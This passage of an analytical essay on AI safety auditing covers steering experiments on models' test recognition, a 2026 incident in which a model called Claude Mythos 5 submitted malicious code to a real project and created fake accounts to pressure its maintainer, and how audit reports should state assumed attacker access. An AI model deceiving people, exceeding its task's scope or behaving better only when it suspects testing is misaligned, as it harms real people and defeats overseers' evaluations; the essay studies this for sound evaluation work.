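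The 100 scenarios probably exaggerate the problem, because they closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, which gave the model more chance to pick up their style than it would have with an unfamiliar test.

### How random vectors change the conclusion

Suppose an auditor runs the experiment on two models and gets the following results. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Model A misbehaves | Model B misbehaves |
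|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1% | 1% |
| Test-recognition vector subtracted | 8% | 8% |
| Random vectors of equal size (average) | 6% | 1% |

The last row shows that random disturbance alone raised model A's rate of misbehaviour by five points, so at most two of its seven extra points depend on the direction of the vector. Random disturbance did not change model B's rate, so all seven of its extra points depend on the direction. Without the last row, the two models look the same, and an auditor might report that each is eight times as likely to misbehave once it stops recognising the test, which the row rules out for model A.

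The part of the rise that belongs to the direction is

$$(M_v - M_0) - (M_u - M_0) = M_v - M_u,$$

where $M_0$, $M_v$ and $M_u$ are the misbehaviour rates with no edit, with the chosen vector and with random vectors. The unedited rate cancels out. A large jump from the unedited rate is therefore no evidence about recognition until the auditor has the random rate too.

Even model A's two-point gap may be noise. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the standard error of the gap between 8% and 6% is about 3.6 points. The auditor would need roughly 2,500 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap that small. Model B's gap is seven points with a standard error of 2.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

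The average over random vectors can also mislead because it hides how much their results vary. A result of 8% would be unremarkable if ten random vectors gave model A rates between 0% and 15%, but worth investigating if all ten gave rates between 5% and 7%. An auditor who tries 14 recognition vectors and reports the best should compare it with the best of a similar number of random ones.

Despite this result, Model A might well behave worse when it fails to recognise a test. This edit disturbs the model too much to show whether it does, but a gentler edit might.

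### Later models and independent tests

Evaluation awareness has grown since Sonnet 4.5. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions testing significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* still lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

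In independent work, Heidari and colleagues tested six open models with between seven and 49 billion parameters. In every model, the activations of at least one layer separated test prompts from records of real conversations better than chance. But another model, acting as judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts. The prompts with the most test-like activations were hardly more likely than others to lead a model to mention testing. For most of the models, a random direction in the activations predicted such remarks about as well as the test-related direction did.

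The researchers then steered four of the models along the test-recognition direction. Steering towards "test" raised the judge's average awareness score (from 0 to 3) by about 0.2 for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and 1.5 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen. Steering the other way, as an auditor would, did not consistently lower the score, mainly because it was already close to zero. Strong edits made a larger Qwen model return empty answers. The study measured how much the models talked about testing, not misconduct, so it supports only the first half of Anthropic's result, that these directions influence what a model writes about tests.

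*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering experiments on open models that had shown a self-preservation bias. Suppressing test recognition did not increase the bias in either of the two models tested. Inducing recognition in Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, cut its self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while the share of answers that mentioned testing rose from 0.8% to 5.2%.

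Two explanations would produce much the same results. The more obvious one is that Nemotron doesn't normally take the scenario for a test but would behave better if it did, in which case the unedited score was a fair measure. The other is that Nemotron does recognise the test and the edit failed to suppress that recognition. Steering in both directions is still worth the small extra effort, because it at least shows whether recognition can affect the behaviour.

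The same experiment was not feasible on Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model. An outside auditor needs the provider's help to repeat Anthropic's work.

### What else the edit may change

The edited state may never occur in real use, because Mishra and colleagues' proof that almost surely no prompt produces a steered state applies to these edits too. Auditors can still learn from the edits if the edited model's behaviour predicts the unedited model's behaviour in use, and they can look for support in unedited runs. Anthropic took 1,000 unedited answers from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and checked whether activity in its four suspect features predicted misconduct. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, it predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test therefore seems to play some part in ordinary behaviour, though the large changes under steering may overstate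 that part.

A more serious worry is that the edit removes the model's caution along with its recognition of the test. The two may be hard to separate, since a model that recognises a test may pay more attention to its own principles, as Anthropic suspects Sonnet 4.5 did. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b along features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features related to scheming, which suggests that changing one concept can easily affect another.

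Vectors that have nothing to do with tests can also cause misconduct. hugobowne's *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes steering the model with emotion vectors. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, or a cautious or perfectionist character had the opposite effect. If a test-recognition vector partly overlapped with a vector for calm, adding or subtracting it could change behaviour because of that overlap alone.

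Random vectors are a poor control for this. Anthropic's random features are a better control than pure noise because they presumably represented real concepts. But the feature numbers in the card run past one million, so ten random picks probably included nothing close to caution or calm. Deliberately steering along directions like those, at equal strength, would test the recognition explanation more strictly.

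Anthropic replies that its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and that its chosen features don't appear to encode ethics. The financial-crime scenarios offer some further support. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned a test there, and its misbehaviour rate stayed at zero under every edit, whereas an edit that removed caution in general might be expected to cause at least a few failures. An auditor could also apply the edit to work that the model shows no sign of treating as a test. If misconduct rises there too, the edit is doing something besides hiding the test.

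Suppression may also be incomplete, because a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them. Heidari and colleagues found only a weak link between activations and words, so silence is a poor measure of success. The edit itself could also reveal the test. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of the edits with no false alarms on unedited inputs. Auditors therefore can't assume an edit is invisible, though the result doesn't show that an ordinary model would notice one. These models had special training, and their skill carried over only to vectors that pointed in directions similar to those used in training.

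If an edit only partly suppresses the model's recognition of the test, this mainly makes good results less reassuring. When misconduct stays at zero after the edit, the model may be well behaved, or the edit may not have suppressed that recognition. A rise in misconduct well above every suitable control still shows that good behaviour in the test depended on something the edit removed, even if it is unclear what.

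### Replays of the July 2026 incident

The question became more pressing after the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. Its reasoning described the people involved as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

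AISI replayed the events in October with simulated tools, so that nobody could be harmed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an intervention that used text for roughly the same purpose as an activation edit. The researchers stopped the run just before the attack and added up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When asked separately, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

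The researchers also put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, several times each.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
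| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

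Activation edits could help with this kind of dispute. Both explanations would be easier to weigh if Opus 5.5's misbehaviour rate stayed near zero with recognition suppressed, and if strengthening recognition made Mythos 5 hold back. The vector would need to be chosen carefully, though, because the replays involve two beliefs that may have opposite effects. A model may behave better if it suspects its conduct is being tested, but it may feel free to attack its targets if it believes they are simulated, as Mythos 5's reasoning suggests. Several of the Sonnet 4.5 vectors concerned fiction or simulation, and others concerned testing. Subtracting a vector that mixed the two could remove both a restraint and an excuse, leaving the misbehaviour rate roughly unchanged.

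The second belief also makes bad results harder to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues want evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real. Mythos 5 had said the same about real people in July. OpenAI has also found remarks about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

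### More realistic tests

The main alternative is to leave the model alone and make the scenario more realistic. Anthropic called for this in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, arguing that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated setting, and none of the models they tested could reliably tell its records from real deployment data. In a realistic scenario, the model's state comes from a real prompt, so the doubts about damaged reasoning and missing caution don't arise.

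A simpler option is to change the instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a special marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to near zero on every dataset, and worked better than any of the vectors. Describing the scenario as deployment did much less, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. But a more capable model might find a sentence denying that this is a test suspicious, and few real users would write one.

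Realistic tests also have drawbacks. The July test included the real internet, and Mythos 5 still wrote that its targets were simulated, while real people received the malicious code. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A convincing imitation takes far more work than a short written scenario, and it may stop working on the next generation of models.

Activation edits can help auditors find out whether they have made a test more realistic. Anthropic proposes repeating its experiments for this purpose. Suppose that suppressing the model's recognition of a test changes its behaviour in a contrived scenario but not in a realistic replacement, even though the edit lowers signs of recognition in both. The replacement is then probably closer to real use, and the auditor can base the misbehaviour rate on unedited runs of it.

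## How an audit report should state the access it assumed

An audit may produce separate success rates for typed requests, steering and fine-tuning. Readers can tell which rates concern them only if the report names the attacker and the access that each rate assumes.

An audit report should state the access it assumed and the failure rate the auditor would tolerate. Without these details, "the model is safe" and "the model can be broken" can both be true of the same model. For example, the hardened Llama 3 resisted typed requests but failed under steering.

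### The parts of a usable claim

| What the claim names | Example |
|---|---|
| The system tested: model version, stage of development, filters and attached software | The version released on 3 March, with the standard filters on |
| The assumed attacker: aims, knowledge, and what they can send, see and change | A paying customer who wants harmful help and can send only text |
| The auditor's own access, including anything the developer refused | Weights and gradients for 20 working days, but no training data |
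| Methods | Hand-written jailbreaks, optimised strings of real tokens, long conversations |
| Budget | Two specialists, $10,000 of computing, up to 50 attempts per request |
| The failure sought, and how the auditor scored it | Compliance with a harmful request, as judged by two human graders |
| The result and its uncertainty | 1 of 400 requests (95% interval: 0% to 1.4%) |
| Events that void the claim | Release or theft of the weights, a fine-tuning service, image uploads, a new model version |

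An audit report should state the model's stage of development in its claim because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught failures like the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

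The software around the model matters too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends that evaluators access a system as its end users would, for instance through an API. This suits a test of the product but would be a poor rule for a whole audit, because an ordinary account gives evaluators no access to gradients and no way to switch off the filters.

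The interval in the table reflects chance in the choice of requests and shows how the same attacks would probably do on similar requests. It does not cover attacks that nobody tried, so the report has to state the methods and the budget beside it.

An audit report should list the events that would void its claim, as well as a date. A hosted text product may change little for a year and then start accepting images, at which point the audit no longer covers everything a customer can send. Theft of the weights would also void the claim, because it creates an attacker whom the claim had excluded.

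### Three levels of evaluator access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a vocabulary for describing an auditor's access. Their three access levels (AL) for outside evaluators of dangerous capabilities combine access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
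|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, the model's written reasoning, versions from several points in training, a version without refusals, control over the filters | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, safeguards and their measured performance, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | Methods of the developer's tests, tool configurations, sampling settings | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
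| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and filters, fine-tuning with a training objective of the evaluator's choice | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employee access | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the evaluation |

Even AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, goes well beyond what an ordinary customer gets, since it lets an auditor turn off the filters and query a version of the model without refusals. Steering and soft prompts require AL3, but fine-tuning is available at AL2. In Che and colleagues' biology experiment, fine-tuning outdid the best text attack on nearly every model, so an auditor at AL2 can run the most revealing of the tampering tests. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies because technical and legal safeguards can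 handle most of the security risk.

These levels describe what an auditor could try but not the attacker, so a reader can't tell from "tested at AL3" whether a customer could cause the failures that the auditor found.

The time column shows the widest gap between recommendation and practice. The recommended twenty business days is four working weeks, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and elsewhere in the paper that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less. Evaluators with so little time can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot build new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the version under test may end up quite different from the one released.

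### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI developers to comply with the AI Act, requires "appropriate" access for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues match their access level AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They consider AL1 the minimum, but say that meeting one of these standards may not be enough to comply and that the Code is open to interpretation.

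The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, fits this scheme only loosely. It entitles evaluation teams to adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", and to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators get adequate access on the same terms. The chapter thus treats activations and gradients as part of ordinary access, whereas Charnock and colleagues put them beyond the state of the art. They were following practice at the time, when they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

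The glossary also presents best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods as different ways of being appropriate, but doesn't specify an amount of access for each. For full risk assessments, developers must use evaluation and elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, so AL1 seems too limited for a model with serious risks.

The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, which includes designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. Evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 who had prepared their tests in advance may therefore have lost less than the gap between 20 business days and one week suggests, though they still had little chance to follow up surprising results.

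The Code's provisions on elicitation and safeguards come close to requiring a threat model. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario, and the Code names fine-tuning as one technique. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore can't rely on a test that assumed users could only chat with the model.

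Developers must name the attackers their security protections should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such an outside group as about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. The insider category also covers AI models that try to copy their own weights. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable model can be downloaded.

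Before release, the developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report on the model. Under the European Commission's text this report includes

- how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities
- what access and resources internal and outside evaluators had
- how the risks with safeguards in place compare with those of the fully elicited model
- the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold.

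The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. These duties cover most parts of a usable claim, but the developer doesn't have to state the assumed attacker for each result. The public gets only a summary, with sensitive details removed, and only where one is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. A member of the public may therefore see a result without learning what access produced it.

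AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. It also recommends sharing system prompts, training details, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant.

The paper's most useful recommendation for auditors is that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model if its users can. By the same reasoning, evaluators should be able to upload images when the product accepts them, and should get the weights when the developer plans to publish them. This is a good minimum, but an auditor with only users' access could not use gradients to search for prompts or run a stress test on a text-only product.

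### Qualified opinions in financial audits

International Standard on Auditing 705 sets out what accountants do when they can't get enough evidence about a company's accounts. If the missing evidence could hide material errors in only part of the accounts, they give a qualified opinion. They state that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the gap in evidence, and they describe that gap in the report. If the possible errors are also pervasive, they decline to give an opinion.

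A company might hire an auditor too late to watch its annual stock count. If other records establish how much stock there was, the auditor can still give an ordinary opinion. Otherwise, the auditor gives a qualified opinion if stock is a modest share of the company's assets, and may have no basis for an opinion if stock is nearly everything the company owns. The standard is stricter when managers themselves limit what the auditor can check. The auditor must then ask them to lift the limit. If they refuse and the effects could be pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practicable and lawful.

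Suppose a developer declines to give an AI auditor a version of its model that has been trained not to refuse requests. A conclusion about typed requests to the chat app might need only a qualification, but a conclusion about what a thief could learn from the model would have no basis, because a thief would remove the refusals and the auditor never saw the model without them. In both cases, the report should say in the conclusion itself that the developer declined, so that a hurried reader will see it.

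The analogy with financial auditing is weaker on standards. Companies prepare accounts under settled rules, so an auditor knows what the claims are and how large an error must be to matter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not normally make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or falsify, and worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science supports it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes to build assessments around such claims and report the results publicly, which would first require developers to write claims specific enough to be falsified.

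Another accounting standard, ISAE 3000, covers subjects other than financial accounts. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the audit firm BABL AI, recommends it for AI, partly because it separates the party that owns the subject matter, the party that measures it and the party that commissions the work. An AI developer may be all three. Charnock and colleagues give an example where this separation matters. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation is worth reporting, but as OpenAI's assertion, because METR had not measured this itself.

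### Attacker ratings in the Common Criteria

A qualified opinion describes evidence that the auditor lacked, but it does not describe the attacker. A better model for that is the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. The developer writes a document that identifies the exact product, the threats it should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings. Evaluators then look for attacks and rate how difficult each one is to carry out.

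The scheme's evaluation manual assigns points to an attack for five things: the time it takes, the expertise it needs, the attacker's knowledge of the product, the opportunity to reach the product, and the equipment. A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential could carry out the attack. The "high" band runs from 20 to 24, and 25 or more is beyond high. A product earns a rating against a class of attackers if it resists every attack within their reach.

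The method can be tried on an edit that deletes a refusal vector from a model's weights. The scores here are a rough illustration.

| Factor | Open-weight model | Hosted model, weights kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a day: 0 | Up to two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Several experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Closely held: 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
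| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 36 |

With the same model, edit and resulting failure, changing only the access moves the attack's score from the bottom of the scale to well past the top. This is why the claim has to include the attacker's resources.

Some features of the scheme fit language models poorly. An attack on a smart card usually ends in clear success or failure, while a jailbreak may work on 6% of requests, so a rating would also need to specify a tolerable success rate. An attack can also become much easier overnight, because the expertise score drops to nearly zero once someone publishes a script. Common Criteria certificates normally last five years, which is far too long for a model that its provider may replace within months. The developer also helps choose the assumptions, so it has the same opportunity as a company under audit to pick a narrow threat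 model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A few evaluators now have much closer access than Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, though it can require redactions.

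METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

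METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The evidence included a version of the report with five passages that were not in the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced a conclusion, which any auditor could do.

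METR saw the evidence behind the October redactions, so an accountant would not call them a limit on scope. Readers, however, know that something important is missing but can't judge whether it would have persuaded them. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors never saw separately from what they saw but could not publish. Not seeing evidence weakens the auditors' conclusion itself, while being unable to publish it leaves the conclusion intact but requires readers to trust the auditors.

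OpenAI chose narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Both periods are longer than 20 business days, but they cover whole programmes of work rather than a single model.

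In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the pilots do not meet Sam Altman's September pledge of evaluators with employee-level access. METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI both work on the premises but under quite different terms, so the phrase "embedded evaluator" conveys little by itself.

Apollo secured OpenAI's permission to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency". METR's right to disclose redactions serves the same purpose. These rights let evaluators describe their own position, but they do not oblige anyone to say which attacker a result assumes.

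*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that a state law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A duty to be audited does not in itself require anyone to disclose the access the audit assumed, and a report that left this out would be hard to use. The EU Code comes closer, since it requires developers to describe evaluators' access, to match the abilities of likely attackers and to name the conditions that would invalidate their conclusions. But the complete account goes to the AI Office, and even that account does not have to combine these details into one statement for each result.

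### One model written up three ways

Suppose auditors with full access test a new model whose developer has not yet decided how to release it. Their test set is 400 harmful requests that were not used to prepare the attacks, and they follow the budget and grading in the table of claim parts above. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Failures | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text, filters on | 1 of 400 | 0.3% (0% to 1.4%) |
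| Typed text, filters off | 6 of 400 | 1.5% (0.6% to 3.2%) |
| Typed text to a copy tuned on ten harmless examples, filters on | 48 of 400 | 12% (9% to 16%) |
| The same copy, filters off | 220 of 400 | 55% (50% to 60%) |
| Steering, filters off | 340 of 400 | 85% (81% to 88%) |

The auditors also spend $5,000 fine-tuning all the model's weights on specialist biology data. Experts then judge 120 of the model's 200 answers about dangerous biology to be accurate and useful, compared with 30 of 200 from a control model that lacked the knowledge before the same fine-tuning. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 37 to 53, so the model already had much of this knowledge before fine-tuning.

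If the developer is going to publish the weights, the conclusion could read:

> Anyone who downloads this model can remove its refusals. The unaltered model complied with 1.5% of harmful requests typed by the auditors. Under steering, it complied with 85% of harmful requests. Experts judged 60% of its answers on dangerous biology useful after $5,000 of fine-tuning, compared with 15% for a control model. An attacker with more money or better data may get further. Nobody can recall downloaded copies, and the developer's filters do not protect them.

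For a hosted product that accepts only text, the order changes:

> Using only text, auditors posing as ordinary customers obtained harmful help on 1 of 400 requests (95% interval: 0% to 1.4%), with up to 50 attempts at each. With the filters off, they obtained it on 6 of 400. Attacks the auditors did not try may succeed more often. Customers cannot steer or retrain this model. When the auditors did so, it complied with most harmful requests and showed substantial knowledge of dangerous biology. Someone who stole the weights could do the same, and the auditors did not assess how well the provider protects them. The conclusion about text attacks no longer applies if the provider publishes or loses the weights, offers fine-tuning, accepts images or audio, or changes the model or its filters.

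If the provider adds a fine-tuning service, the text result for the original model remains true but no longer describes the worst that a customer can do:

> A customer can weaken this model's refusals with ten harmless training examples. The provider accepted the auditors' examples. With the filters on, the tuned copy then complied with 12% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the untuned model. With the filters off, the rates were 55% and 1.5%. The model complied with 85% of requests under steering, but customers cannot steer it. The auditors tried only one small training set, so other sets may do more damage.

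The report should list the fine-tuning failure under tampering and state that customers can cause it. Otherwise, readers will assume that every tampering result requires stolen model weights.

The write-up gives the tuned copy's results with and without filters because the filters stop about 78% of its harmful answers.

The report should keep the paragraph on tampering, even though the text-only provider would probably prefer to drop it, because it shows how much depends on keeping the weights secret. Readers also need its figure to compare the expected harm from theft with the harm from typed attacks. The auditors should not average the five rates in the table, because the result, about 31%, would not describe any actual attacker.

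### Whether readers notice the qualifications

The obvious objection is that people will remember "safe" or "85%" and forget the rest. Security certificates have had a similar problem. In 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, a respectable assurance level. The requirements it met assumed a well-managed network without hostile users, and called for protection only against accidental or casual attempts to break in. Connecting a computer to the internet violated those assumptions, but a buyer who knew only the assurance level would not have known this.

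Better placement of the qualification would help somewhat. In all three write-ups above, the sentence with the main number also indicates who could cause the failure or how, so a newspaper that quotes the sentence also quotes the qualification. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) does the same in its first sentence, agreeing that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low and adding that the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

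Stating its assumptions more prominently would not have made the Windows certificate useful, because they did not match the way many people used the product. An auditor who accepts a developer's assumed attacker therefore has to say whether that attacker resembles the people who will have access, because if not, the conclusion is not useful however it is worded.

Many readers will skip the details about what access the audit assumed, but regulators, insurers and companies choosing a model have reasons to read them closely. These readers can correct a misleading headline only if the report includes those details.

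### What attackers could learn

Disclosure might also help the people the audit is meant to guard against. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to replicate it. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian position also allows for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks to prevent misuse and to keep test material out of future training data.

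Very little in a qualified claim falls into those categories. An auditor can report that an optimised string of tokens defeated the refusals without printing the string. Safe reporting is harder when the general idea is dangerous. "Ten harmless examples are enough" would have been a valuable hint before researchers published it. The auditor can then tell the provider first and publish after a repair. For outside evaluators who test models after release, the EU Code generally limits the delay a developer can impose to 30 business days. It allows longer delays in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

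An auditor's findings on an open-weight model are most useful before release, while the developer can still repair the model or keep the weights private.

Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but it is unrelated to jailbreaks, and labeling every omission "security" would hide the difference. Auditors can give the reason for each omission in a few words.

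The access statement reveals little, but any reader, including an attacker, who learns that the auditors had 20 days and no gradients could work out which attacks they did not try. The developer can remove the attacker's advantage by giving the auditors gradients.
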